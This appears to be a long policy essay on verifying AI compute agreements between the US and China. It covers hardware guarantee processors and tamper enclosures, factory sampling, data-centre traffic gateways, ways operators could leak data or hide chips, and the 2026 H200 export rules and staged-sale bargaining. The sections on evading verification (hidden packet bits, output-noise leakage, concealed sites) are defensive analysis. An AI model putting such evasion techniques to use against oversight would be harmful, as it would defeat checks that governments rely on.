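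A specification can also be open while the firmware that implements it stays closed. Customers can read the source code of Nvidia's monitoring agent, but the agent passes on measurements that Nvidia's own firmware produces. A signed message in the correct format gives little assurance if nobody outside the company knows what the measured code does. If the source code is published, an outside engineer can compile it and check whether its hash matches the vendor's reference value. Caliptra's code is public, which helps, but Caliptra is a small part of a chip whose other firmware can remain secret. For this reason, Petrie and colleagues want the whole security processor to be open and auditable. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) also calls for it to be standardised, so that different states could examine the same design.

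Optional features cause a less obvious failure. DIN complained that under the draft of TPM 2.0, "a compliant TPM need not implement the command" unless the command was marked as mandatory, so one compliant product could lack a function that another needed. The draft also set no minimum length for RSA keys, so a compliant product could use a key too short to be secure. DIN suggested detailed profiles for particular kinds of device, with stronger guarantees. An AI chip profile could make every function in the basic check mandatory and let vendors add others, as long as no verifier depended on them.

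Vendors can find most of these problems by bringing their products together and testing every combination. Five chips and four verifiers make 20 pairs, which a few engineers could test in a week. If the only pairs that work are from the same company, the specification is not yet a useful common standard, even if every product is certified.

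## Making the hardware credible to a rival

An American chip could pass every conformance test in a Chinese laboratory, and the laboratory would still have two good reasons not to rely on it. The published design may contain an undetected weakness that someone inserted deliberately. Even if the design is sound, the chips that arrive may not match it.

The first worry has arisen before. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) mentions speculation that the US National Security Agency planted subtle weaknesses in two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. People suspected these standards even though anyone could read them.

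The second worry is harder to settle. A leading chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative knows of no way to image them all without destroying the chip. In theory a laboratory could scan one layer, strip it off and scan the next, but this wouldn't prove that any other chip was the same. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* cites research showing that a manufacturer could sabotage a chip without adding circuits or changing the layout, which would be nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope.

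Engineers have proposed two ways around this. They could build a small security device that both sides can trust and put it next to each AI chip, or they could leave the chips alone and check what goes in and out of the data centre.

### The guarantee processor and its enclosure

FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee) is the best-developed version of the first idea. Petrie and colleagues propose sealing each AI chip, or several together, in an enclosure with a second chip called the guarantee processor. All data and instructions going to or from the AI chip would pass through this processor, which could sign statements about what the AI chip had done.

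Suppose an agreement limits the computation in a training run, and a company trains a model on 20,000 chips. A check could work like this:

1. Each guarantee processor counts the operations that its AI chip performs for the run.
2. It signs and encrypts the count, then sends it to another guarantee processor, which adds up all 20,000.
3. That processor signs a statement that the total is below the limit. It does not release the total, the model or the training data.

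The rival would rely on the guarantee processor, so it would not need to inspect the AI chip's billions of transistors. Inspecting the guarantee processor would be a much smaller job. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a circuit that verifies a signed licence with only about 40,000 transistors. A complete guarantee processor would be far bigger, but specialists from two countries could still hope to understand all of it.

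The enclosure protects the secret keys from whoever owns the chip. In Petrie and colleagues' design, sensors detect an attempt to open it and trigger a circuit that wipes the keys, so the device can no longer sign anything. The circuit could also permanently disable the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses. That capability sounds a lot like the kill switch that China's regulator asked Nvidia about. The designers would keep the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that no outside message could trigger it. A suspicious buyer would still need to confirm that the finished device had this separation.

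A simpler enclosure only has to show that somebody has opened it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests these tamper-evident designs for places that inspectors can visit and where misuse doesn't have to be stopped immediately. A third kind derives a secret key from tiny physical irregularities in the enclosure, so that damaging the enclosure destroys the key. The enclosure can surround one chip, a tray of accelerators or a whole rack. Enclosing whole racks takes fewer seals, but technicians would presumably have to break one whenever a part inside failed. Any of these enclosures would also have to let out a great deal of heat.

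An enclosure may not be able to keep out a state that has the device in its own laboratory for months. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of flexHEG is feasible, though they expect early versions to compromise on security. Cankaya doubts that anyone will soon be able to fully protect unguarded hardware against a highly capable state. The disagreement is smaller in practice, because Aarne and Petrie also expect inspectors to check randomly chosen devices for tampering, at least at first. A joint regime should therefore budget for inspectors whichever enclosure it chooses.

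### Three ways to agree on a design

Aarne and Petrie expect an international body to start with a better-than-nothing standard based on existing technology. They describe three routes to something more permanent.

**Reviewing an existing design** is the cheapest option and probably the fastest. Engineers from both sides would go through a finished security processor and ask its designers to justify each choice. Commercial products are poor candidates, because companies build them in a hurry, to resist attackers weaker than a government, and often tie them closely to their other chips. Open projects such as Caliptra and OpenTitan are more promising, though they would need more money. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Hardware AI Governance Lab* anticipated releasing its first design profile for governance hardware in late 2026, which might give reviewers something to start from. However,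 because reviewers see the design only after it is finished, they can ask why a designer picked a particular constant or circuit but can't watch the decision being made. A very suspicious state may decide that no review is thorough enough.

**Designing something new together** deals with that problem. If an American engineer proposes an odd-looking component, a Chinese colleague can object before it goes in, and the two teams can settle on a choice that worries neither of them. American and Soviet technical teams worked together on nuclear verification during the Cold War, so the idea is plausible. But joint design is probably the slowest route. Export controls could stop engineers from sharing what they know, and each government might fear that it was teaching the other how to protect, or attack, military electronics. Most of the extra cost would be engineering time, which adds little to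 the price of each device if many chips use the design.

**Duplicating the parts** requires the least cooperation. Each bloc designs and makes its own guarantee processor to the same specification, and every device contains both processors. If their outputs differ, the device locks. A hidden function in the American processor would achieve nothing unless the Chinese one had the same function. Countries outside both blocs could trust the device too, as long as they believed the blocs were not colluding.

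Aarne and Petrie illustrate the cost of adding a second small processor with security costs that rise from 5% to 10% of the cost of the chip. On $10 billion of chips, that would be $1 billion instead of $500 million. The percentages are examples, not estimates, but it is fair to say that the processor costs little compared with an expensive accelerator.

Duplication also makes the device less reliable, which is less obvious. If the device locks whenever the two processors' outputs differ, a fault in either processor stops the chip, so breakdowns from this cause would be about twice as common. A government that could deliberately make its own processor fail could also stop its rival's chips. The device still needs a part that compares the two outputs. Both sides must trust that part and the enclosure around it, or else put one bloc's enclosure inside the other's.

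Aarne and Petrie also suggest that each bloc could make the enclosures for the other's chips. China would have a strong incentive to make the enclosures for American chips secure, as would the United States for Chinese chips. They would not have the blocs make each other's guarantee processors, because the bloc that designed a processor could include a deliberate flaw that let it restrict the other's computing.

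States can choose a different way to make each part of the hardware credible. Reviewers can check a processor's logic and software fairly systematically, sometimes with mathematical proofs. Physical protection is a less mature science, so Aarne and Petrie would focus joint design there. That seems the best plan for two states that can work together at all, since it limits joint design, the slowest approach, to the part that needs it most. Duplicate processors make more sense if relations are so bad that neither side would believe a review.

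### From the factory to the customer

A design that both sides trust is of little use if the factory makes something else. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviews ways of protecting chip production and finds none sufficient alone. It recommends several layers of protection, with the strictest checks on the most critical chips and neutral organisations doing some of the verifying.

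Aarne and Petrie describe what the layers could look like for flexHEG devices:

1. **Fabrication.** Representatives of each major bloc stay on site, with security cameras throughout. Where possible, the machines are set up to produce only the approved design, and switching to another one requires the international body's permission.
2. **Independent testing.** Someone other than the manufacturer tests every guarantee processor. A random draw decides which testing facility gets which chips, so a corrupt manufacturer can't steer altered ones to a corrupt tester.
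3. **Shipping.** Parts travel between facilities in tamper-evident packaging.
4. **Final sampling.** Inspectors take perhaps one finished device in 1,000, try to make it misbehave, set off its tamper response and image some of the chips in detail.
5. **Delivery.** Each customer gets a random selection of devices. Even if a government slipped a bad batch through, it could not be sure of buying that batch.

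Independent security researchers would also get randomly chosen devices to attack, and intelligence agencies would earn rewards for breaking into the production process. Most of this would be very hard to arrange at a leading factory such as TSMC's, where inspectors could learn valuable trade secrets. It would be easier to arrange for a guarantee processor that an older factory could make.

The arithmetic of the fourth step is simple. If inspectors pick each device with probability p, they miss any one altered device with probability 1 − p. They miss all n altered devices with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so

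chance of sampling at least one = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If inspectors test each device with probability p = 0.001, the chance that they test at least one of 1,000 altered devices is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. To raise that chance to 95%, they need (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p must be about 0.3%, or one device in 334. For a production run of a million, they would test about 3,000 devices instead of 1,000.

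| Altered devices | Chance of sampling at least one, at 1 in 1,000 | Sampling rate needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1 in 4 |
| 100 | 10% | 1 in 34 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1 in 334 |
| 10,000 | More than 99.9% | About 1 in 3,300 |

These figures assume that the laboratory recognises every altered device it tests. If it recognised only half of them, the 63% would fall to 39%. Better tests could therefore help as much as larger samples.

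The table also shows that sampling can deter cheating that requires many altered devices. A government that wanted to train a large model in secret would need thousands of them, and inspectors would very probably find one. But a single altered device might be enough to steal a protected model, since the model's owner could load the model onto it, thinking the device was secure. The chance of sampling that device at this rate is 0.1%. The Oxford Martin report likewise concludes that inspecting finished hardware cannot guard against an attack that needs only one modified piece. To stop such an attack, a regime would have to rely on the earlier layers and on limiting what any single device can reach.

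Oversight would continue after delivery. Aarne and Petrie want operators to hand over broken devices for verified destruction, and they suggest each device log when it is on or off. An unexplained week without power could mean someone had taken the device to a laboratory.

### Checking the data centre instead

The Oxford Martin report gives several reasons for scepticism about adding new mechanisms to AI chips. Nvidia, Huawei or both might have to take part, and chips with the mechanisms would take several years to become a meaningful share of those in use. Even then, nobody could fully inspect the finished chips. The report describes verification hardware elsewhere in the data centre as more promising. Engineers might be able to design, build and deploy it with as little as several months of focused effort. Because this hardware has a narrow job and often doesn't need the most advanced manufacturing,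 states could make it together in an older factory, or choose chips simple enough to examine afterwards.

The most detailed design comes from Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. It works on the data centre's outside connections:

1. Every cable between the AI chips and the outside world runs through a gateway.
2. The gateway computes hashes of the traffic and sends only those to the inspecting state. The operator keeps the traffic itself.
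3. Later, the inspecting state picks some of the hashes at random, and the operator loads the matching data into a secure facility.
4. Computers there confirm that the data fits the hashes, repeat the calculations and check them against the agreed rules.
5. The inspecting state learns the result but never sees the data.

The operator can't change the data without changing its hash, so it can't make up an innocent explanation after the challenge. By the same sampling formula, if the operator has misreported 0.1% of its records, 3,200 random challenges have a 96% chance of hitting at least one of them, no matter how many records there are.

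The gateway also contains chips, so the operator might fear that the inspecting state had built it to leak secrets. A passive splitter addresses this by giving the operator a copy of everything the gateway sends out. The operator can then recompute the hashes and would notice anything extra. In its simplest form, the splitter is two glass fibres fused together. It has no logic that could hide a function, so both sides can examine it under a microscope.

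Operators could also try to hide messages in parts of a data packet that normally hold arbitrary numbers. The gateway overwrites these with random values, but whoever picked the values could use them to send messages too. Both sides therefore pick. Each commits to a secret bit, then both reveal them, and the gateway uses

shared bit = operator's bit XOR inspector's bit,

which is 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they match. As long as one side chose at random, the result is random, and neither can change its bit after seeing the other's.

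Avoiding trust in a single processor takes a lot of work, but electronics that both sides trust have been hard to build. Cankaya says nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying, and never managed anything beyond extremely simple chips. If that record is a guide, the guarantee processor is a very ambitious goal.

### A data centre that both sides have verified

The secure facility in steps 3 and 4 would handle some of AI companies' most valuable secrets. The Oxford Martin report proposes a neutral, mutually verified data centre that the parties would build, maintain and guard together. The operator could bring its model and the inspecting state could bring secret tests, for example for a banned capability, without either seeing what the other had brought.

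The parties would have to agree on where to put the building and what would happen to it if one of them left the agreement. The building would also be a prime target for spies. The Oxford Martin report cites earlier work that found that few institutions, if any, can withstand a sustained attack by the most capable states.

Cankaya would put the secure facility inside the operator's own site, so that confidential data never leaves it, even in encrypted form. Each side would bring a computer it trusts. Both computers would run the same check, and nothing would come out unless their results matched. An operator would probably find this easier to accept than sending its best model abroad. But every large site would need its own facility, with guards and inspectors whom both sides accept. A neutral centre could serve many sites, so it might be cheaper once there are many.

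### How far the gateway has got

Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration gateway to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months. Cankaya thinks a complete system will need to cost less than 10% of what the monitored hardware costs, and ideally less than 1%, to be politically and commercially acceptable. Nobody has yet built a complete system to compare with that target.

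Testing has started, however. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo describes its own pilot, which records network traffic and repeats calculations on a rack of Nvidia H200 accelerators. The startup Lucid Computing is running a separate test on racks of H100 servers, in which a government-funded team attacks the mechanisms, controls the test plan and publishes all results, including failures. Results like these would be more useful to a rival than a vendor's assurances, though the Chinese government would presumably want its own team to test the mechanisms too.

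The main technical gap is that a dishonest operator could hide information in small variations in the model's output. Inspectors have to tolerate these variations because running the same AI calculation twice can give slightly different answers. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that, in the worst case, a very large data centre could leak a one-terabyte model this way in under three days. Making the calculations exactly repeatable would close most of the gap, and some developers already do this in production.

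The design also assumes that the gateway is the only way data can leave the building. Guards, cameras and radio sensors have to ensure this, and inspectors have to confirm it. A mismatch could mean cheating, a software bug or a faulty chip, so the two sides would need to settle beforehand how to investigate one. Otherwise, a single week of mismatches could end the agreement.

None of this has to be perfect. Cankaya's standard is that cheating doesn't pay if

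chance of detection × cost of being caught > expected gain.

A government that wants to cheat in secret has to evade every layer of verification every time. But if it believes that a breakthrough in AI would be decisive, it could expect so large a gain from cheating that a modest chance of detection would not deter it.

### The chips outside the monitored buildings

A gateway reveals nothing about a data centre that inspectors don't know exists. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying or enforcing AI agreements and sorts their measures into three tasks for inspectors: stopping monitored chips from being used to break the rules, bringing newly made chips under monitoring, and finding existing chips that aren't monitored.

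They expect the first two tasks to remain feasible even if an agreement has to cover fairly small clusters. Finding hidden chips is the task that fails first. As a last resort, inspectors can have a monitored site switched off, and states could track or halt production because so few factories make advanced chips.

How easily a site can be detected depends mostly on its size. A site with about 10,000 H100-equivalents draws around 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that is visible from space. One classifier that used satellite images found every such site in its sample and missed four smaller ones. With 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a hotel's. With 100, everything fits in a 12-metre container. If a government is actively hiding a site, Koopmanschap and Barten don't think anyone can rule out even 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

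Ownership records help somewhat. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think others could trace much of the rest, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. That is about ten times as many as a frontier developer may use to train one system, although the untraced chips are probably scattered among many owners.

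The 10,000 figure comes from a single open study, and intelligence agencies can probably do better. More seriously, Koopmanschap and Barten do not model how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. Switching off a data centre is a dependable last resort when the inspector controls the switch, but in a rival's country the rival controls it. So their optimism about the first two tasks applies best to governments that already want to enforce the rules at home.

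### What a national mandate can add

If states rely on gateways, much of what a chip security mandate requires no longer matters. A gateway works with old chips, Chinese chips and chips without security features. Inspectors at the data centre already know which country it is in, so they don't need timed pings to check.

The ping could even conflict with Cankaya and colleagues' gateway, which might hold packets for 10 ms so that their timing can't carry hidden messages. If the gateway delayed both the challenge and the reply by that much, the chip would appear up to 2,000 km farther from an outside landmark server, enough to turn a clear pass in Kuala Lumpur into a failure. Engineers could avoid this by putting a landmark server inside the monitored perimeter, but someone would need to plan for that before writing the rule.

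A mandate does help the Oxford Martin report's other approach, which uses confidential computing. This feature of recent AI chips hides data from the machine's operator while the chip processes it, and lets the chip prove which code it ran (attestation). The chips could then produce the hashes themselves, and a rule requiring every vendor to support attestation would extend this ability to more chips. But the report warns that Nvidia did not intend the version on its Hopper chips to resist sophisticated physical attacks, and a rival would still depend on Nvidia's keys. The feature is more convincing as a second layer beside the gateway, since a cheat would have to defeat two systems with different roots of trust.

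A chip register is probably the most useful thing a mandate could contribute. When Cankaya's proposal appeared online as *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a reader objected that the design needs mutually trusted chip tracking at the very least, because a government and its companies could build data centres without the other side knowing. Cankaya agreed, and called this a very important problem that the design leaves to politics. Aarne and Petrie also want a register, so that inspectors know which chips to examine and whom to hold responsible. They would extend it to data centres, chip factories and chipmaking machines.

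The record that the June amendment allows would be a good start, but Beijing would have no reason to believe an American list of exported chips. Spot checks could make it more believable. Washington could give Beijing a hash of the whole record, so that nobody could edit it unnoticed, and then let Beijing choose entries for joint inspection. If 1% of the entries were false, 300 random inspections would find at least one with 95% probability. But this would only test the chips on the record. To find chips missing from it, inspectors would need the factories' production counts, which are much easier to keep from the first day of a mandate than to reconstruct ten years later.

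## Offering chip sales in exchange for verification

Even with a trustworthy gateway and an honest register of chips, a rival would need a reason to let inspectors in. American chips are an obvious offer, because Chinese AI companies want more of them than they can get. But "chips for verification" can mean three quite different bargains.

In a conditional sale, the seller sets terms about who may have the chips and what the chips may be used for. In a monitored sale, the buyer also lets the seller check the chips after delivery. In a reciprocal deal, the buyer gets chips and both countries open an agreed part of their computing to the same checks.

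| Bargain | What the buyer accepts | Whose computing gets checked |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional sale | Promises about users and uses | Nobody's, beyond the records the buyer supplies |
| Monitored sale | Checks on the chips it bought | The buyer's American chips |
| Reciprocal deal | Checks on an agreed share of its computing, including its own chips | Both countries' |

Only the reciprocal deal provides verification in both directions. A monitored sale would give China no information about American training runs, though it can look like a step towards the reciprocal deal because chips respond to challenges and inspectors visit buildings.

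### The H200 rule

The United States tried a conditional sale in 2026 with the H200, an Nvidia accelerator that reached customers in 2024. President Trump had said after a 2025 summit with Xi Jinping that approved Chinese customers could buy the chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on January 15. It replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review of license applications for chips that were already on sale in the United States and fell below set limits on processing performance and memory bandwidth.

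Exporters had to supply nine certifications. The main terms were:

- The processing power sent to China and Macau could not exceed half of what American customers had received, for use at home, since the product first shipped.
- Exports could not delay any American order or take factory capacity away from chips for American users.
- No military, intelligence or weapons user could have the chips or connect to them remotely. The buyer had to describe how it screened its cloud customers, and the exporter had to list remote users from China and seven other places.
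- A cloud company could not pass on model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to an undisclosed user without the Bureau's permission.
- The exporter had to describe the physical security at the receiving site.
- An independent American laboratory had to test a sample from each shipment on American soil.

The laboratory only had to confirm that the chips were no more powerful than the exporter claimed. None of the certifications required a chip to verify its location after delivery or the buyer to admit an inspector. The Bureau could confirm the exporter's statements by "any methods it deems appropriate", which might include a timed ping, but no buyer had agreed to answer one.

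The testing also let the United States tax the chips. Factories in Taiwan make the H200, so each chip had to enter the United States for testing before going on to China, and a separate proclamation put a 25% import tariff on it when it arrived. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, suggests that routing the chips through the United States may have been a way around the constitutional limits on taxing exports.

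### What critics and defenders said

The cap on sales to China was large. CNAS estimates that Nvidia had sold two million H200s by the end of 2025, about 85% of them (1.7 million) to American customers, so China could buy half that number, or 850,000. Adding a similar AMD chip brings the total to the equivalent of about 890,000 H200s, more than twice the 390,000 H200 equivalents that CNAS expects Chinese factories to produce in 2026. McGuire's *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), puts the cap at around a million H200s, and perhaps another million of the older H100s. The two estimates differ mostly in their assumptions about how many chips stayed in the United States and which models the administration would approve.

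McGuire calls the rule "strategically incoherent". Memory and factory capacity were scarce everywhere, so an exporter who took the supply certification literally could hardly sell anything to China, but if officials read it loosely, it would protect nobody. He also doubts that the Commerce Department could ever prove a certification was knowingly false. The most likely buyers included Tencent, which the US Department of Defense lists as a Chinese military company, and the rule relied on such companies to keep the Chinese military from using their machines.

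CNAS makes the same complaint, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) likewise judged the licence terms difficult to audit and enforce. As a partial remedy, CNAS proposes requiring location verification for the exported chips, which would have added monitoring to the conditional sale. Verification would help show whether a buyer had moved the chips to a military site, though military users could still access them through the cloud.

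The government's case was mainly commercial. The Bureau of Industry and Security quoted its head, Jeffrey Kessler, as saying that controlled sales "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) argues further that the sales would take revenue from Chinese competitors, fund research into the next generation of American chips and keep leading Chinese developers reliant on American technology. ITIF opposed the 25% fee because it would work against these aims. Officials also stressed that the best chips would stay in the United States. However, AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* notes that the H200 has about 32% more processing power and 50% more memory bandwidth than Huawei's 910C, then China's best chip.

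The commercial case may be right, but it doesn't address the criticism about enforcement. It also gave Washington little reason to ask for checks, and Washington is unlikely to get inspections in return for sales it is rushing to approve. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people, that Kessler pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster.

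It also mattered that the change of policy followed trade negotiations between the two countries. CNAS expected Beijing to use uncertainty about its own response as leverage before a Trump–Xi summit planned for April 2026. Trade negotiators had good reason to settle prices and quantities, but a reciprocal deal would need people who could discuss access to American data centres, a subject probably handled by a different ministry.

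### What reached China

By May, the US government had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described deliveries as negligible even though more buyers had licences. By then, the obstacle was largely Chinese government policy. Customs officers had reportedly told agents in January that the chips could not enter China, and the government had told technology companies not to buy them "unless necessary".

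China later let in some H200s. The first went to ByteDance and Tencent in August under Chinese import licences, according to James (2026), *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Each company's American licence was understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside the mainland. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story from early November, reports that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each. Around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong, according to two unnamed people.

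On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China, after selling $2.4 billion of them there in the quarter that ended on October 25. *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (Reuters, 2026) reported that she gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reported that Nvidia also left the sales out of its forecast.

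These figures don't fully match. At $25,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would pay for about 96,000 chips, far fewer than the reported stockpile. Nvidia may have booked the rest in other quarters or not yet counted them as sold, or the unnamed sources may have been wrong. Either way, Chinese buyers received far fewer chips than the American cap allowed, mainly because their own government held the rest back.

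In 2026 the United States offered China hundreds of thousands of accelerators with no tracking requirement, and Beijing mostly declined. This is a problem for proposals to offer China chips in exchange for inspections.

### Surveillance and dependence

Beijing has given two sorts of reason for its caution, and they need different answers.

One concern is surveillance, which was at issue in the dispute over Nvidia's H20 chip. On July 31, 2025, just after Washington had agreed to let the H20 back into the Chinese market, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia. It told the company to explain the risk of "backdoors" and hand over supporting documents, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia denied the accusation. The next day a commentary in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, said Nvidia would have to offer convincing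 proof of security to regain the trust of Chinese users.

Inspections by Chinese laboratories or shared control of keys could help meet that demand for evidence about hardware, though the demand was surely rhetorical in part.

The other reason is dependence, which inspection can't remove. Even if Chinese engineers certified a chip as free of backdoors, Washington could still cut off the supply. Reports on the H200 in 2026 mostly attribute Beijing's restrictions to this worry. The H200 rule required no tracking, so Beijing's reluctance to import the chips suggests that dependence alone can block a sale. This inference is uncertain, because officials who suspected hidden functions in the H20 may well have suspected them in the H200 too.

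American policy has also changed too often to reassure a buyer. After years of restricting such chips, Washington opened the way to H200 sales in January 2026, and by November Nvidia had stopped shipping them. *U.S. chip policy on China* (Moretti, 2026), a column in the Chinese state magazine *Beijing Review*, called the American approach "flawed and unstable" in January, before most of this had happened. The column is about trade, but the same instability would trouble a government deciding whether to reveal its data centres in return for future deliveries.

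### Closing the overseas route

Chinese companies can also rent American chips in other countries. The US Bureau of Industry and Security moved to restrict this with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19. Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those that online shops use.

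"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 760 H100s. This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that linked data centres count together towards this threshold and that the duty continues after the sale, so an operator that later takes on a large Chinese customer also needs a licence. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain one. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except for American-owned companies whose suppliers file reports.

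The government's stated aim is to stop companies from avoiding limits on physical shipments by renting remote access (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). This makes sense as enforcement, but the rule relies on operators to investigate who their customers are, which neither a location ping nor a satellite can show. Checking the threshold properly would require measuring how much computing each customer uses, and a cap on training runs would need much the same technology.

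Closing the overseas route has a mixed effect on bargaining. Chinese developers need physical chips more, which gives Washington more to offer, but they also have more reason to buy from Huawei. The January rule also kept the presumption of refusal for Chinese-owned data centres abroad, so any H200s the Chinese get will sit inside China. McGuire calls this a double-edged sword. It protects American cloud companies from competition, but it puts the chips where outside inspectors would find it hardest to visit them.

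### Proposals for trading access for checks

*Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, by Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, is the most detailed plan for rewarding secure chips, and it deliberately excludes China. The plan, part of rebuilding.tech's Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook, would lower the annual limit on advanced chips that a company in certain riskier countries could import without a licence, from the equivalent of 1,700 H100s to 200. Chips with a new "High Security" certificate would keep the old limit. To earn the certificate, a chipmaker would have to show that its chip resisted tampering and could either verify its location or become much less useful to unauthorised users, for example by slowing its connections to other chips when its operating licence lapsed. Location checks could count towards the certificate after 60 days, and the harder features after ten months.

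The exemption that Burga wanted to amend was part of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which Commerce never enforced and formally rescinded in November 2026. The idea could still be used without the rule, because a regulator could attach the same reward to almost any licence. It differs from the sales to allies and Gulf states that came with assurances between governments, because the better terms depend on the chip itself.

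Burga excludes China and Russia because a determined state might defeat any of these mechanisms. In other countries, his plan has little downside because it only tightens the rules for ordinary chips. If a security feature fails, the country ends up with no more chips than before. If the US would otherwise ban sales to China, a failed mechanism would leave China with chips it could not have bought. But from January to November 2026, the US licensed sales to China without requiring any mechanism. Adding checks to those sales would have had the same limited downside as Burga's plan, since the sales were going to happen anyway. The case for excluding China is therefore strongest when the US is otherwise willing to refuse the sale.

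In 2025, Haydn Belfield, an AI governance researcher, proposed a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. An international agency would certify each state's regulation of frontier AI, and states without a certificate could not import advanced chips. The same standard would apply to every state, which is a large improvement on restricting a list of adversaries. But losing access to imported chips would be a disaster for Brazil, a serious problem for China and a minor one for the United States, whose own companies design them. Belfield also imagines the United States and its allies running a joint frontier AI project, and China might compare their position to that of the recognised nuclear powers. To be reciprocal, the agreement would need a different penalty for American violations.

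*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests that no bargain may be necessary at the start, because China may follow the United States' example if it guards its AI chips carefully. This is plausible, because both governments would suffer if terrorists obtained the means to build dangerous AI, and a state can copy a good security practice without admitting it. China's response to the H20 is evidence against it, since Chinese officials treated American talk of guarding chips as a threat. Even if imitation worked, each national system would report only to its own government, so neither side could tell whether the other was guarding its chips from smugglers or hiding them from inspectors.

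### A staged sale, with numbers

A reciprocal deal could deliver the chips in tranches, with each tranche depending on checks in both countries. Suppose, for illustration, that the United States and China agree on 300,000 H200s, at $25,000 each, over about two and a half years. That number of chips is more than Beijing seemed ready to import in 2026 and about a third of the American cap.

| Tranche | Chips | Total delivered | Checks that both countries must pass before the next tranche | Chips the buyer forgoes by stopping |
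|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | A joint visit to one declared data centre in each country | 290,000 |
| 2 | 30,000 | 40,000 | Signed registers of an agreed group of sites, and 300 random chip inspections per country | 260,000 |
| 3 | 60,000 | 100,000 | A working gateway at one large site in each country for three months | 200,000 |
| 4 | 100,000 | 200,000 | Gateways at every site in the agreed group | 100,000 |
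| 5 | 100,000 | 300,000 | None, because no tranche follows | 0 |

The sites would include Chinese ones with many Huawei chips and American ones with many of Nvidia's latest chips. Without these sites, the deal would be a monitored sale with a few symbolic visits.

Would the buyer keep cooperating? Let *v* be the value to China of each further chip, after paying for it and putting up with the checks, compared with its next-best option. Let *g* be what it would gain from each chip already delivered by escaping the checks. Looking only at the chips, cooperation pays as long as

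*v* × chips still to come > *g* × chips already delivered.

Say *v* is $10,000 and *g* is $4,000. If China ended the inspections after the second tranche, it would lose $2.6 billion in chips it had yet to receive and gain $160 million. After the fourth, it would still lose $1 billion and gain $800 million. After the fifth and last, it would lose nothing and gain $1.2 billion, so a purely commercial buyer would end the inspections as soon as that tranche arrived.

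One remedy is for the buyer to deposit $5,000 per chip with a bank that both sides trust. The deposits would total $1.5 billion, enough to outweigh the $1.2 billion, and the bank could return them gradually as the chips aged. Another remedy is to have no last tranche and to keep offering spare parts and newer models for as long as the checks continue.

The reciprocal deal has a further advantage that the inequality leaves out. If China stopped cooperating, it would also lose its view of American data centres, and that loss would be just as large after the fifth tranche as after the first. In a monitored sale, once the chips have arrived, the buyer cooperates only out of habit or in the hope of future business.

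The United States could also cheat, as the seller. It might collect the Chinese registers and then find a reason to cancel the third tranche, or refuse inspectors at its own sites. Withholding chips would then punish China for an American violation. The parties could instead put each tranche in a warehouse in a neutral country before the relevant checks began. If China passed and the United States failed, the custodian would still release the chips. American law would have to allow this in advance, since export rules would otherwise still apply to the chips in the warehouse. The Hong Kong stockpile suggests that storing very large numbers of chips is practical, although they lose value in storage.

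### When China can supply itself

The least reliable number in the example is *v*, because it depends on what Chinese factories can make. If better Huawei chips brought *v* down from $10,000 to $4,000 while the American offer stayed the same, China would do better to stop after the fourth tranche, when stopping would lose it $400 million and gain it $800 million. At $1,500, it would do better to stop after the third.

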